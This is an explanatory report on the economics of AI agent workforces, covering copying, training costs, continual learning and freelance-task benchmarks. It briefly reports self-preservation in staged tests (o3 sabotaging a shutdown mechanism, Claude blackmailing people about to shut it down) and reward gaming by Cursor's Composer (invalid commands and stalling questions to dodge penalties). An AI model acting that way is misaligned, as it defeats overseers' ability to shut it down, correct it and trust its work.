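# Synthetic labour forces: the economic and security implications of AI systems and robots that can replace skilled workers at scale

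## What a synthetic labour force is and what it replaces

A synthetic labour force is a large body of AI agents or robots that does skilled work under the direction of one person, firm or state. Skilled work means work that people now do for pay after long training, such as writing software, reviewing contracts or repairing machinery. AI agents that do part of this work are already on sale, mostly for programming and office tasks. A workforce that could do nearly all of it, including physical work, is still a projection, and much of the writing on the subject is about what would happen if someone built one.

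Unlike an ordinary tool, a synthetic labour force carries out assignments itself. A spreadsheet makes an accountant faster, but the number of accountants still limits how much accounting a firm can do. With AI agents, the firm can get more accounting done by running more agents. The line is blurry, since a lawyer may ask a chatbot about one clause and later hand the same underlying model a whole contract. A single-purpose industrial robot runs without an operator, but it falls outside the definition because engineers have set it up for one operation, such as a row of welds on a car door, and it cannot do other work until they set it up again.

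Such a workforce fits badly into the usual division between labour and capital. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call it artificial labour and describe it as labour-like in production and capital-like in ownership. It does tasks that would otherwise need a worker, but an investor can own it and buy more of it. A hospital, by contrast, can only hire a human surgeon's time, and it cannot have more surgeons made to order. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system can displace a worker through cost and scale alone, so the definition does not require a machine that thinks as people do.

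Vendors also use the phrase "synthetic labor", but they disagree about what it covers. NewsUSA's *How to Think About AI in the Workforce* (2023), a promotional article, credits the company Mission Control with coining it and reports that its chief executive contrasted AI as a labour force with tools like Microsoft Word. KnowledgeLake (2024), which sells document software, then put a trademark sign on the phrase and applied it to a package that includes workflow automation. Mission Control AI (2026), by contrast, describes its synthetic workers as "not chatbots or workflows". The software company Salesforce prefers "digital labor", and the trade publication No Jitter noted the shift in vocabulary from technological tools to technological workers. Among economists, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, uses "synthetic labor" for AI that does cognitive tasks, whoever directs it. Of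 the vendors' pitches, PL Network's directory entry *Mission Control* is closest to the one-operator sense, offering the customer 10,000 synthetic workers "at your command". The vendors' pitches are advertisements and give no measure of what the workers achieve.

### Models, copies and agents

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a written question into an output such as a written answer. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, reports that the language models beneath current agents have hundreds of billions of parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer first runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and gradually adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the next word better. Later rounds include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts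 the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Inference means running a trained model to do work. Developers measure and price that work in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word memo is roughly 4,000 tokens. A copy is one running instance of a trained model. Thousands or millions of copies can run at once if the operator can pay for the chips, and the cost of training the model once is spread across all of them.

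An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it act. The operator states a goal, and the model writes a next step, such as a web search or a command to run a program. The software carries out the step and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. OpenAI's Codex, released in May 2025, does multi-step software engineering this way. As an example of an ambitious goal, Hadfield and Koh quote an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

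The number of AI copies running is a poor measure of how much work gets done, so it helps to distinguish two units. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one AI agent, whatever it achieves. A digital worker is the amount of inference that does as much work as one human worker, on tasks the AI can do. If no client would accept the output of a thousand agent-workdays, that output counts as zero digital workers.

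### How labour markets ration skill

Large amounts of skilled work have so far had to come from people, and the terms on which they work limit how much of it one employer can command.

Skills take years to learn, and each person has to learn them separately. Training a surgeon takes a decade or more. When she retires, the hospital cannot transfer her knowledge to her successor, and she could never have written some of it down.

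A full-time employee also works only about 1,900 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Because the best lawyer in town has time for only so many cases, there is work left for the second best. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance market in which an agent could hold several jobs at once, and found that raising this capacity let the agents with the best reputations take a disproportionate share. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 when a single agent takes everything, was 0.70 when all the jobs required the same skill and 0.24 when they required 64 different ones. The agents in that test acted at random, so the concentration came from the rules of the market, not from clever bidding.

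Wages and hiring do more to limit how much skilled labour an employer can get. An employer has to pay roughly what rivals would pay, and a sudden hiring drive pushes wages up. Hiring is also slow because employers can't observe skill directly. They rely on references, interviews and trial periods, and still make mistakes. Even a rich employer can only hire existing specialists, and the supply of new ones depends on what students chose to study years earlier.

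Finally, workers can withhold their labour. Some slack off, and employers respond with supervision and bonuses. Others quit, strike, refuse an order, or tell a journalist what they have seen. All this costs employers money, but it also means that rulers and firms alike need the consent of many people for any large undertaking.

Machine workers loosen most of these limits, though the last less clearly than the rest. Hadfield and Koh observe that designers can, at least ostensibly, set an agent's rewards so that it has no reason to shirk. But they also report experiments in which AI models resisted instructions: OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and Anthropic's Claude showed a tendency to blackmail people who seemed about to shut it down. These were staged tests, and the behaviour was nothing like a strike. Commercial models also decline some requests because their developers trained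 them to, so the power to refuse lies with the developer. An operator who has a model's parameters can try to train the refusals away.

| | Human workers | AI agents and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining skill | Years for each person | One training per model; every copy has the skill |
| Working time | About 1,900 hours a year | Up to 8,760 hours, less faults and repairs |
| Jobs at once | Usually one | As many as the operator can run copies |
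| Price | What rival employers would pay | Chips, power and the supplier's margin; no wage floor |
| Expansion | Slow hiring from a fixed pool | Fast for software if chips are free; factories must build each robot |
| Effort | Some shirking | No dislike of work, but the agent may pursue the wrong goal |
| Refusal | Can quit, refuse or strike | Limits that a developer or supplier sets; some resistance in tests |
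| Secrecy | Can leak to press, courts or rivals | Can leak through faults, records or intruders |

### Tasks and jobs, substitutes and complements

Machines automate a task when they do a piece of work that a person used to do, but they automate a job only when nobody needs to hire a person for it any more, which is much harder. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that a human fills it as long as any task in the bundle needs one. If machines could do 90% of all tasks, and each job consisted of ten tasks drawn at random, machines could do every task in only about 35% of jobs (0.9 to the tenth power). In the other jobs, whatever machines cannot do becomes a bottleneck task, which limits the output of the tasks around it. Real jobs are not random sets of tasks, so the 35% only illustrates how far the share of jobs automated can fall below the share of tasks automated.

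The jobs that have disappeared entirely tended to be narrow. "Computer", for example, was once the title of a person who did calculations for a living. That job was close to a single task, so once a machine could do it, there were no other tasks to keep anyone employed.

The effect on the workers who remain depends on whether the machine substitutes for them, by doing their tasks in their place, or complements them, by making their own output more valuable. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) places managers and nurses among the workers whom AI tools help without replacing, and coders and data analysts among those with whom AI competes. In its model, coders and analysts are partly protected because the AI industry hires them to train and check its systems.

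A machine can replace some work and still raise wages, depending on how easily it substitutes for labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives a threshold using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when their relative prices change. In that model, more AI raises wages as long as the elasticity between AI and labour is below one divided by the share of ordinary capital in production. The extra output that AI makes possible then raises demand for workers by more than replacement reduces it. Above the threshold, more AI lowers wages. If ordinary capital's share is a third, a common assumption, the threshold is 3.

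### From Hanson to Shulman

Economists have known since David Ricardo's work of 1821 that machines able to stand in for workers could have drastic effects on wages. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a formal treatment of the case where the machine can do whatever the worker can. The finished paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), recalls what happened to horses: carriages made them more useful, and then cars replaced them. Its simplest model writes output as

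$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

where $A$ is the general level of technology, $K$ is ordinary capital and $M$ is ordinary computers, which complement labour. The novelty is in $L$. It adds human labour $H$ to the labour of intelligent machines $U$, as if the two were the same thing. While such machines cost too much to build, $U$ is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough to be worth building, their number grows as fast as investors care to pay for, and human wages fall along with the price of computers.

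To estimate the effect, Hanson set $\alpha$ at 0.25, $\beta$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.02, and assumed that population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. In his model, the economy grows by 4.3% a year without intelligent machines. With them, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. Growth is faster partly because the growth of labour depends on computer prices, which fall by about 35% a year in continuous terms, instead of on population growth. It is also faster because output can buy more labour, which then produces more output. If customers insist on human service for some things, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months.

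The model leaves out depreciation and lets new machines appear instantly, both of which raise the growth it predicts, although Hanson considered it conservative because technology in it does not speed up as the economy grows. To argue that such growth was not absurd, the paper cited his earlier projection that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years. The median date for that change was around 2025, which has passed without it.

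The 2001 paper mentions "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains, as one possible route to these machines. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society made up of them. Its workers are emulations of a small number of exceptionally productive people, copied in vast numbers, and competition among the copies drives wages down to about what it costs to run one. Some copies are made for a single task and end when it is done.

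The independent researcher Carl Shulman does without brain scans and asks what physics would permit. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a podcast interview from 2024, he supposes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do whatever the most capable people can, running as efficiently as a brain. The calculation goes like this:

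1. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Humanity uses about 10¹³.
2. Capturing 5% or 10% of that sunlight would supply about a million watts for every person alive.
3. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so a million watts could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person. Spent on robots at 100 watts each, about what a human body uses, it could run 10,000 of them.
4. A machine that never sleeps works 8,760 hours a year. At $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed, that is $876,000 of labour.
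5. Fifty thousand such workers would therefore do $43.8 billion of skilled work a year for each human being. Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion.

The last figure uses present wages, which would fall with so much new labour. Shulman accepts this and expects the price of a lawyer's time to collapse relative to the price of a piece of toast. The dollar figure is therefore best read as a measure of the quantity of labour. That quantity depends on an energy supply about a thousand times today's and on hardware as efficient as the brain, which current chips are not. Shulman estimates that an H100, a widely used AI chip, computes at close to the rate of a human brain, though with less memory. The chip draws up to 700 watts, thirty-five times what the brain uses, but even at that rate the same energy would run some 1,400 brain equivalents per person.

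The argument depends more on the software assumption. Computers already do billions of times as much arithmetic as people ever did by hand, yet nothing like Hanson's growth rates followed. Shulman argues that arithmetic was one narrow input, and that more of it brought diminishing returns because the other inputs did not keep pace. Doubling a population can double output because it adds every kind of worker at once. He estimates that each doubling of computing power has historically brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. He expects that fraction to rise towards one, or past it, as machines take over more of the tasks in the economy. He also thinks it more likely than not that a transformation broadly like the one he describes will at least clearly begin within twenty years. If the fraction stayed near a fifth while AI systems kept taking on new kinds of work,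 that would be evidence against his view.

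## Training once and running many copies

Shulman's calculation includes energy and hardware costs for each extra machine worker but no training costs, because all the copies share the cost of one training run. By contrast, a country's second thousand surgeons cost about as much to train as the first.

Suppose, for illustration, that a training run costs $1 billion and the resulting model runs as a million copies that each work 2,000 hours, roughly one human working year. Training then adds $0.50 to the cost of each of the two billion hours worked. Now suppose a professional's education costs $300,000 and the professional works 60,000 hours over a thirty-year career. Education then adds $5 to the cost of each hour.

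The $5 an hour for training professionals stays the same however many a country trains, but the $0.50 for training the model depends heavily on how much work there is for it. Training would add $5 an hour with 100,000 copies and $50 with 10,000. Developers also replace their models far more often than every thirty years, which leaves less time to recover the cost of training each one. But a supplier can spread that cost over all its customers, so no single operator needs to run a million copies. These figures exclude the cost of running the copies, and the supply of chips limits how many can run.

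### Why twice the chips can mean four times the output

Spreading the fixed cost of training over many copies makes each hour of work cheaper. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for the research group Epoch AI in March 2025, argued that copying also changes how fast output grows as an operator adds chips. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while running one copy takes only a few dozen. A developer that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so that each copy gets more done.

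To put a size on this, Erdil and Besiroglu write output as a function $f(T, I)$ of the compute spent on training, $T$, and the compute spent on inference, $I$. They make two assumptions:

1. For a given model, doubling inference compute doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. So $f(T, I) = g(T)\cdot I$ for some function $g$.
2. Training and inference can stand in for each other. If the developer divides training compute by $x$, it can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by $x^c$, where $c$ is a positive constant.

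The second assumption reflects choices that developers already make. They can train a small model for longer than usual, so that it gives good answers with little inference compute. Or they can use less training compute and have a weaker model reason at length, or attempt a task many times and keep the best attempt. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that $c$ is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, a tenfold cut in training compute requires a tenfold increase in inference compute to compensate.

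Setting $x = T$ in the second assumption and then applying the first gives

$$f(T, I) = f(1,\; I\,T^{c}) = g(1)\cdot I\,T^{c}$$

so output is proportional to $I \times T^c$. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by $2^{1+c}$, which is 4 when $c$ is 1. If $c$ were only 0.5, the figure would be about 2.8, still more than double. Human economies get something like this from research, which makes everyone more productive, but they cannot also copy their workers.

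Erdil and Besiroglu accept that training and inference compute can usually be exchanged over only a few orders of magnitude, but they show that this is enough as long as the two grow together. Suppose $c = 1$ and the exchange works only while training compute is between a tenth of inference compute and ten times it. A developer starts with 10 units of training and 1 of inference. It raises inference to 100 units by running more copies, and output rises a hundredfold. It then cuts inference tenfold and increases training tenfold, which leaves output unchanged with 100 units of training and 10 of inference. Both inputs have grown tenfold and output has grown a hundredfold, while the ratio of training to inference has stayed within its range.

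Efficiency can't improve indefinitely, because a computer needs at least about one arithmetic operation to produce a token, and at some level of training the model stops getting noticeably better at a given task. The result therefore holds for only a limited number of doublings, and nobody knows how many. The first assumption is also questionable, because a thousand agents can review a thousand contracts but can't review one contract a thousand times faster. The argument also values output at constant prices, although four times as many contract reviews would presumably sell for less apiece.

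### An economy that builds its own chips

Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI workers make computer chips and nothing else matters. The stock of chips is $K$. A fraction $q$ of them does training, the rest do inference, and all output goes into more chips:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = (1-q)\,K\,T^{c}, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = q\,K$$

In the first equation, the growth rate of the chip stock is $(1-q)T^c$, so the stock grows faster as training compute accumulates. In the second, training compute accumulates faster when there are more chips. Each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before, because new chips also make the existing workers more productive. In Hanson's model, by contrast, growth with intelligent machines is fast but steady.

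Erdil and Besiroglu plot the case where $q$ is one half, $c$ is 1, and $K$ and $T$ both start at 1. The equations can be solved exactly for those values. The first doubling of the chip stock takes 1.05 units of time, the next three take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30, and the stock becomes infinite after about 3.14 units. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equations must fail before then. They assume that chips never wear out and that making more of them takes no mines, factories or power stations, and they leave out the ceiling on useful training. The model shows why copying pushes towards accelerating growth, but it can't be used to predict when growth will accelerate or how fast.

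In the toy economy, training compute also accumulates indefinitely, as if developers kept improving a single model. In practice, a developer usually trains a model, freezes its parameters and sells access to it until the next version is ready. Human employees, by contrast, do much of their learning after they start work.

### How copies can share what they learn

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on sequences of professional assignments, distinguishes two places where an agent can keep what it learns. One is the model's parameters. The other is the software around the model, which can store notes and instructions for later use. New parameters reach every copy that runs on them, and a new note reaches every copy that reads it. (Robots can pool experience in similar ways, and in either case a mistaken lesson travels as easily as a sound one.)

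Cursor, a company that sells programming software, has trained a model's parameters on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how the company updates Composer, its coding model, in a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version.
2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards.
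3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's parameters in line with those rewards.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, in case it has become worse at something.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. In a controlled comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

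Those gains are real, but they took a great deal of experience. Epoch AI estimates in a later article on digital workers that a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in a working day. At that rate, a billion tokens is about 4,200 working days, or seventeen years, and each Composer cycle uses billions. A programmer who needed seventeen years of practice to make 2% more of her edits stick would seem a slow learner, though the comparison is loose because the percentages don't measure skill directly and people don't learn from tokens.

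Training on live use also gave Composer chances to game its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the rewards. They argue that real users make such tricks easier to notice than a simulation would, which is plausible for programming, where users see within the hour whether an edit works. They also expect feedback to arrive less often as agents take on longer tasks.

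Developers can also transfer skill between models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. This takes more training compute but makes every later hour of work cheaper, so it saves the most money when the small model will do a lot of work. Specialising a model for one kind of job can also save money. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on a later version of Composer, reports that the model costs an average of $0.44 a task, against $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer scored 63.2% and Opus 64.8%. That benchmark is likely to favour Cursor's model, but the price difference is about ninefold, so Composer could still be better value even if it were somewhat less capable than its score suggests.

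Most of what deployed agents learn is stored in files rather than in their parameters. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which many agents read and write a common set of notes. A company can give all its agents a read-only store and keep separate stores for individual users. A log records which agent wrote each memory and in which session, and the company can restore an earlier version or delete an entry. In May 2026, Anthropic added a feature called dreaming (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A scheduled process reviews past sessions for mistakes several agents have made and methods they have converged on, then reorganises the notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) presents the feature as a research preview that customers have to request.

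Customers report large effects. The Japanese company Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, and the legal software company Harvey says that dreaming raised completion rates about sixfold in its tests. Both figures come from Anthropic's marketing, which doesn't give the starting rates or describe the tasks. An agent that repeatedly fails on the same file format can improve enormously from one line of notes, and it's hard to know how much of either gain came from simple fixes like that.

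A more deliberate way to share a method is to write an instruction file, often called a skill, that tells an agent how to do one kind of task. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how people write and maintain these files, found a median length of 1,678 tokens (about 1,260 words) in shared collections and 1,114 tokens for files meant for personal use. Such a file is much cheaper to produce than a new model, but every copy has to read it each time it does the task. Training the method into the model's parameters costs more but adds no reading afterwards.

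Agents don't yet write these files reliably for themselves. In *SkillsBench* (2026), files that people wrote and selected raised agents' results by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. When one session of an agent wrote the file and a fresh session used it, results were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no file. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found the opposite for a system that also evaluates and manages the skills it creates. On the tasks those skills covered, the system scored 85.24% with its own files, 81.17% with human ones and 74.92% with none. The two results are compatible if the problem is using a first draft unchecked.

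### Whether agents get better at a job

If copies could learn from work as people do and pool what they learned, a million of them working eight hours a day would gain about 133 careers' worth of experience every day, assuming a career is 60,000 hours. Epoch AI makes the same point more cautiously, saying that millions of digital workers that learned from their work and shared the knowledge could pick up missing skills very quickly.

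In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Patel (2025) argued that the first step, teaching a model the job, was missing. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at such work. His human editors also made mistakes at first, but they noticed what he liked and improved, while the models did not. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and writing instructions for the next student, who has to play from the instructions alone. He argued that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

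Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped where it was in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He was disagreeing with the AI researcher Trenton Bricken, who had argued on Patel's podcast that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate them within five years. Neither forecast can be checked directly because progress continued, but two sets of researchers tested Patel's claim about learning in 2026.

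*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It gives agents sequences of related problems in six fields, each with some hidden regularity that an agent could discover along the way. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names and prices in cents for some products and dollars for others. An agent that works this out early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes format, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

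To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every problem. They then computed

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with history} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

The best system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a gain of 25.4%, which means that a system scoring 40 out of 100 without its history would score about 55 with it. The agents learned something, but they missed most of the possible improvement. Some repeated early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them, and on the epidemiology problems they learned almost nothing.

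The best method was also the simplest, which was to keep the whole history in the model's context. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain fell to 18.2%. A dedicated memory system called Mem0 did about as well as full history when both ran on GPT-5.4, but another, ACE, gained only 8.6% at more than three times the cost. This fits Patel's complaint that a summary loses the reasons behind a decision. It is also a problem for a large workforce. A single agent can reread its own history for a while, but no model can read the full histories of a million copies, so pooling what they learn depends on summaries, where these systems were weakest. Asawa and colleagues tested sequences of at most tens of problems in most fields and did not test systems that update their parameters.

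*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, uses assignments closer to a job. It has 120 sequences of five assignments each, in 89 professional roles, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. In one sequence, about an engineer whose employer relies on an old processor design, the agent reviews which later fixes matter, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes a notice to customers. All the models had frozen parameters but could keep notes. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 sequences, even with feedback and a second try at each failed assignment. The second try raised the median system's result by 5.3 percentage points.

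These scores don't show whether the agents learned from experience. The median pass rate was 62.5% on the first assignment and 8.33% for completing all five. But an agent with a steady 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would complete all five only 9.5% of the time, so most of that fall would happen even if the agent learned and forgot nothing. The later assignments also have longer checklists. Isolating the benefit of experience would require a comparison with agents whose notes were wiped before each sequence, which the published results don't include. The exam does show that current agents seldom complete a connected series of professional assignments, and that the software around the model matters. With the same six models, one agent program passed 28.17% of assignments on average and another passed 16.75%.

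In autumn 2026, Patel's description was still mostly accurate, though less starkly so than in 2025. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), an October survey, likewise reports that agents can't reliably improve over long deployments and keep repeating errors. In a December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel had predicted that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026. He expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Memory and dreaming look very much like the first part of that forecast. Because he expected progress to come in stages, he also doubted that the first laboratory to make progress would gain a large lead over the others.

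The same essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), discusses the money that laboratories spend on teaching models to use particular programs, such as web browsers and Excel. Patel argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. This argument is too simple a guide to what an AI workforce can do in the meantime. A $1 million course in spreadsheets costs $1 a copy if a million copies use it, so a developer can afford to teach almost any skill that many employers want. A course in one small firm's habits, at the same total cost but for only ten copies, would cost $100,000 a copy. The inability to learn on the job therefore matters most for knowledge specific to one workplace, such as a client's preferences or the reason nobody touches a certain piece of code.

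### Forgetting, privacy and ownership

Updating the parameters continuously would be the natural remedy, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on new material overwrites what it learned before. *Continual Learning Exam* recounts that research showed this effect in 1989. The network stores everything in the same parameters, so an adjustment that helps with one task can make it worse at another. Researchers have since tried mixing old examples into new training, protecting the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, and adding new parameters while leaving the old ones fixed.

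Researchers disagree about how hard catastrophic forgetting is to solve. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton recommends a method of his own and has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Google is still working on the problem, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* offers a new way for language models to retain what they know. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues went further with a model that adjusts its own parameters after training. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, explains that they tested the model by giving it a damaged version of itself to repair, and that larger models did better. Success at repairing known damage doesn't establish that a model can learn a new job without losing the old one.

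Storing lessons in files avoids overwriting a model's parameters, but lessons from one task can still interfere with others, though less severely. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, found that an instruction learned on one family of programming repairs could hurt an agent's work on others. Sorting the instructions by family, and showing the agent only the relevant ones, raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a further set of 27 trials, the sorted memory beat an agent with no updates by 0.055 and a single common memory by 0.063, so the common memory did slightly worse than no updates at all. An operator that puts every copy's lessons into one store may therefore make its workers perform worse.

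Copies that work for different customers can't always share what they learn. Anthropic's service keeps an agent's memories within the customer's own workspace, and Rakuten gives this as one of its reasons for trusting it. If a law firm's agents discover a better way to draft a merger agreement, a rival firm's agents don't learn it. Most customers would insist on this separation to protect their clients' privacy and their own methods, but it means that a million copies spread over a thousand companies share lessons only with other copies at the same company. Cursor avoids this limit by training one model on interactions from many customers. However, a customer might reasonably object to training its competitors' agents, and removing one customer's influence from a model's parameters is much harder than deleting a line from a file. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular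 organisations, which would again keep some of the learning separate.

These barriers matter least to an operator that owns both the model and the work. An AI laboratory whose agents write its software can train the next model on everything those agents do. A government that runs a model on its own computers, using its own files, can do the same. The remaining obstacles for these operators are mostly technical.

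## How much skilled work AI agents can now do unaided

The value of an AI workforce depends first on how often a single copy of the model can finish a job without help, because running more copies multiplies whatever skill the model has. The acceptance rate, p, is the chance that one attempt by an AI produces work that a paying client would accept. If p is 0.9, an operator can hand over most of the work and deal with the exceptions, but if it is 0.1, somebody has to find the one good result in ten and may need the skills of the worker the AI would replace.

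Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing models, are a poor guide to p. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and that developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. A few newer benchmarks use work that clients have paid for or tasks that employees do regularly, and models do much worse on most of these.

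### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients on the marketplace Upwork. According to Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000, in 23 fields. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives an average of 29 hours and $600 per project. One of the longest, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations, took a freelancer 60 hours. The designers chose projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so the set leans towards design, video and other multimedia.

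An agent receives the client's brief and input files and must produce the finished files. Human judges, taking the position of a reasonable client, compare them with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. This is close to p but not identical, since a client might accept slightly worse work at a tenth of the price.

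In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5, but judges had graded only 218 of its projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the test was complete. Counting the missing projects as failures would have given 14.6%. The later 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240. With that sample size, Fable 5's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 21%, but the rise from 2.5% is much too large to be luck.

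Part of the rise may come from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour for each project, on computers that lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The agents still worked in Linux, which can't run Photoshop, so they used free substitutes. More time and software had done little for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored about 4% with both.

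The July tests also added a worker-critic loop, because agents tend to think too well of their own output:

1. A worker agent attempts the project.
2. A separate critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client would.
3. The worker revises the files in response.
4. The two repeat this until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out.

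The Center for AI Safety found that the loop improved results and helped agents turn extra spending into better work. But it published no score for an older model with the loop, so it's hard to tell how much of the jump from 4% to 15.8% is due to Fable 5 itself.

Failed work often looks good at first. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier models', but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be rendered from was untextured and malformed.

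### Why an AI judge was too generous

Having people open and compare hundreds of project files is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. The judge opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its threshold so that its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3%. They then tested it on two models outside that group. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

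Even if the judge passed every project that people accepted, people had rejected 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed and 56% of the Opus 4.8 ones. A company that relied on this judge to check its agents' work would send its clients more bad projects than good ones. The judge was still useful for comparing models, since it ranked them in nearly the same order as people did.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging a project takes much the same skill as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, and current agents are weakest at operating professional software. The worker-critic loop may have added to the problem, because a worker that revises until an AI critic finds no more faults will mostly fix the ones an AI can detect and leave the ones only a person would notice.

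### Success doesn't fall with the length of the job

A popular way to summarise progress is the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation group METR developed mainly on software tasks. Researchers record how long each task takes a skilled person and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With $\beta$ equal to 1 and a horizon of four hours, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks but only 12% of tasks as long as the average freelance project.

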